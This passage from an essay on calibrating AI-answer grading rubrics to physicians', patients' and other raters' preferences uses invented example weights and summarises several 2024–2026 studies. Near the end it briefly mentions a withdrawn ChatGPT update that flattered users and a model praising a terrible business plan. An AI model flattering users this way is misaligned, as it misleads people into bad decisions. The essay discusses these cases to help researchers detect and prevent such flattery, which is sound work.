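Suppose that physicians and patients compare answers to health questions, and the researchers record three things about each answer: whether it is free of medical errors, whether it is easy to read, and whether it cites a guideline. The simplest way to estimate how much a group values a criterion is to use pairs of answers that differ only on that criterion. If the group picks the answer that meets it with probability p, then

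weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A weight of 0 means that the criterion has no effect on the group's choices. These invented results show how often each group picked the answer that met the criterion, with the weight in brackets:

| Criterion | Physicians | Patients | Patients shown the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free of errors | 90% (2.20) | 60% (0.41) | 85% (1.73) |
| Easy to read | 60% (0.41) | 80% (1.39) | 80% (1.39) |
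| Cites a guideline | 70% (0.85) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |

Most real pairs differ on several criteria at once. A fitting program can then estimate the weights together from

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_1 × d_1 + w_2 × d_2 + w_3 × d_3))),

where d is 1 if only A meets the criterion, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a similar method, fitting weights so that rubric scores predict rankings of answers, although language models supplied its rankings.

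For example, three models' answers might meet the criteria at different rates. Each model's score is the weighted average of its three rates. With the physicians' weights, model X scores (0.9 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.85) / 3.46, or 83%.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Answers that meet the criterion* | | | |
| Free of errors | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Easy to read | 50% | 80% | 95% |
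| Cites a guideline | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| *Score* | | | |
| Physicians' weights | 83% | 70% | 50% |
| Patients' weights | 59% | 80% | 85% |
| Weights of patients shown the errors | 72% | 80% | 70% |

Physicians rank X first, Y second and Z third, and patients rank them in the reverse order. Once patients see the errors, Z falls from first to last, so its lead depended on their not noticing its mistakes. Patients still prefer Y to X because they value readability more than physicians do and don't care about citations.

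A rubric for patients should therefore keep the error criterion, add or strengthen the readability criterion, and report citations separately. A rubric for clinicians can keep the physicians' weights. Y would score higher on the first rubric and X on the second, which is reasonable if the two audiences need different things from an answer.

The number of pairs limits how far we can trust the new order. If the 85% came from 100 independent choices, the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 92%, which gives a weight between about 1.3 and 2.4. With the readability weight unchanged, Y stays first throughout that range. But X and Z change places at a weight of about 1.56, so we couldn't tell from the study which of them comes second.

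Weighted sums can also hide serious errors. In the example, half of Z's answers contain a medical error, yet its final score is only two points below X's because good readability offsets the errors. A rubric can prevent this by giving serious errors large negative points, much as MQM does with major mistranslations, or by failing any answer that contains a dangerous error.

### How far published studies have gone

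No published study appears to have completed all six steps. The closest is Psychias and Gao's *AD4EDU* (2026), on audio description that tells blind and low-vision students what is on the slides in university lectures. Psychias and Gao drew up 45 rules, 24 of them from professional guidelines. Four blind or low-vision raters then chose one description from each of 400 pairs. In 250 of these, the descriptions differed on only one type of rule, as in the simplest version of the example above.

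Some rules matched the raters' preferences much better than others. When the descriptions differed in whether they explained what the lecturer was pointing at, a language model applying the rules matched 89.1% of the raters' choices. When the descriptions differed in length, it matched only 16.5%, because the rules favour short descriptions and the raters preferred long ones. Psychias and Gao suggest making the rule about pointing compulsory, treating rules such as those on terminology as revisable defaults, and adapting length to each user.

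They call this a hypothesis and did not test revised rules on new raters. The four raters also agreed poorly with one another (alpha 0.14). More importantly, they heard each description on its own, so a longer one never drowned out the lecturer. The median usable pause in the lectures was half a second. The same people might prefer shorter descriptions in a real lecture, so revising the rules based on this test alone could make them worse.

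In *ProactBench* (2026), eight crowd workers compared ordinary AI answers with answers a model wrote using a rubric, and preferred the rubric-guided ones in about 80% of 144 comparisons. Lay people can therefore like what a rubric produces, but because they judged whole answers, we don't know which criteria helped or whether any made the answers worse.

Szymanski and colleagues propose that experts write criteria before seeing outputs and that lay users add theirs during usability testing. They haven't tried this in practice or checked whether criteria from different sources lead to more reliable scores.

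### Criteria that experts can't state or keep fixed

The procedure assumes that experts can write down what they value. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that doing so may not help much. Nine experts from language technology research and the IT industry scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Lin and colleagues then adjusted a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to imitate each expert, giving it the expert's professional background and, in some versions, the criteria the expert claimed to use.

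Adding the stated criteria made the model's scores less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by 3.2 percentage points on average across all nine. Experts may rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing. But most of the drops were under five points, and several probably reflect a difference of only one to three scores. A larger model might also have made better use of the criteria. The study is a good reason to fit weights to experts' choices instead of relying on the criteria they state, but it doesn't show that written criteria are useless.

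The experts' own scores changed too. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 25% had fallen by a point and 37.5% had risen by one. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, and the percentages would fit as few as eight. Even so, anyone calibrating a rubric should have experts repeat some of their judgements, because a rubric can't match an expert's scores more closely than the expert's own second attempt does, except by luck.

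People also change their criteria while grading, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. Nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to write tests for an AI system that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and those five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs if most of the items were proper nouns.

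Drift can improve a rubric, as it did when the dietitians noticed that answers were hard to understand. But changing the proper-noun rule relaxed the standard to fit what the system could do. Szymanski and colleagues raise the same worry and compare it to overfitting. Newer tools such as Attune, described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), build on the idea that people discover criteria by looking at outputs, so the final test on new outputs becomes more important.

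A calibration study can limit rubric drift by having experts write their first criteria before they see outputs and record a reason for each later change. Once the rubric is final, they should regrade the early outputs. Otherwise, two identical answers could get different scores because one was graded before the rubric changed and the other after.

### Flattery, length and readers' needs

The procedure uses public votes to find disagreements for people to investigate. A popular quality enters the rubric only after someone has named it and checked that people still want it when they understand what they are getting. Without that check, calibrating a rubric to public taste could reward flattery and long answers. OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update shows what can happen when a company instead trains on users' approval.

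Flattery is hard to spot in a single reply, so researchers could show raters that the model praised a terrible business plan as warmly as their own. If raters then change their minds, they had missed a flaw, and the rubric should keep its criterion against flattery. Some will probably still prefer the flattering answer, which might justify a warmer tone, but the safety exception should apply where praise could lead someone into a bad decision.

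Rubric scores can still favor longer answers. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), they generally picked the better answer less often when the worse one was longer or more heavily formatted, especially on chat and safety questions. But in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers had no advantage. The criteria may explain the difference, since a rubric that gives points for layout or thoroughness encourages padding. Researchers can test for this by adding an irrelevant paragraph to some answers. If the scores rise, the rubric needs changing. A blanket penalty for length would also be a mistake, because length can be useful, as the blind and low-vision raters seem to have thought.

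The opposite objection is that a rubric written only by experts ignores the people who will use the answers. The dietitians' first criteria support this objection, because a rubric based on them would have given no points for clarity. But people can misunderstand an answer they find clear, so asking the public which answer is easier to read doesn't test whether they understood it. For medical answers, researchers could ask readers what they would do next and have a physician check whether that would be safe.
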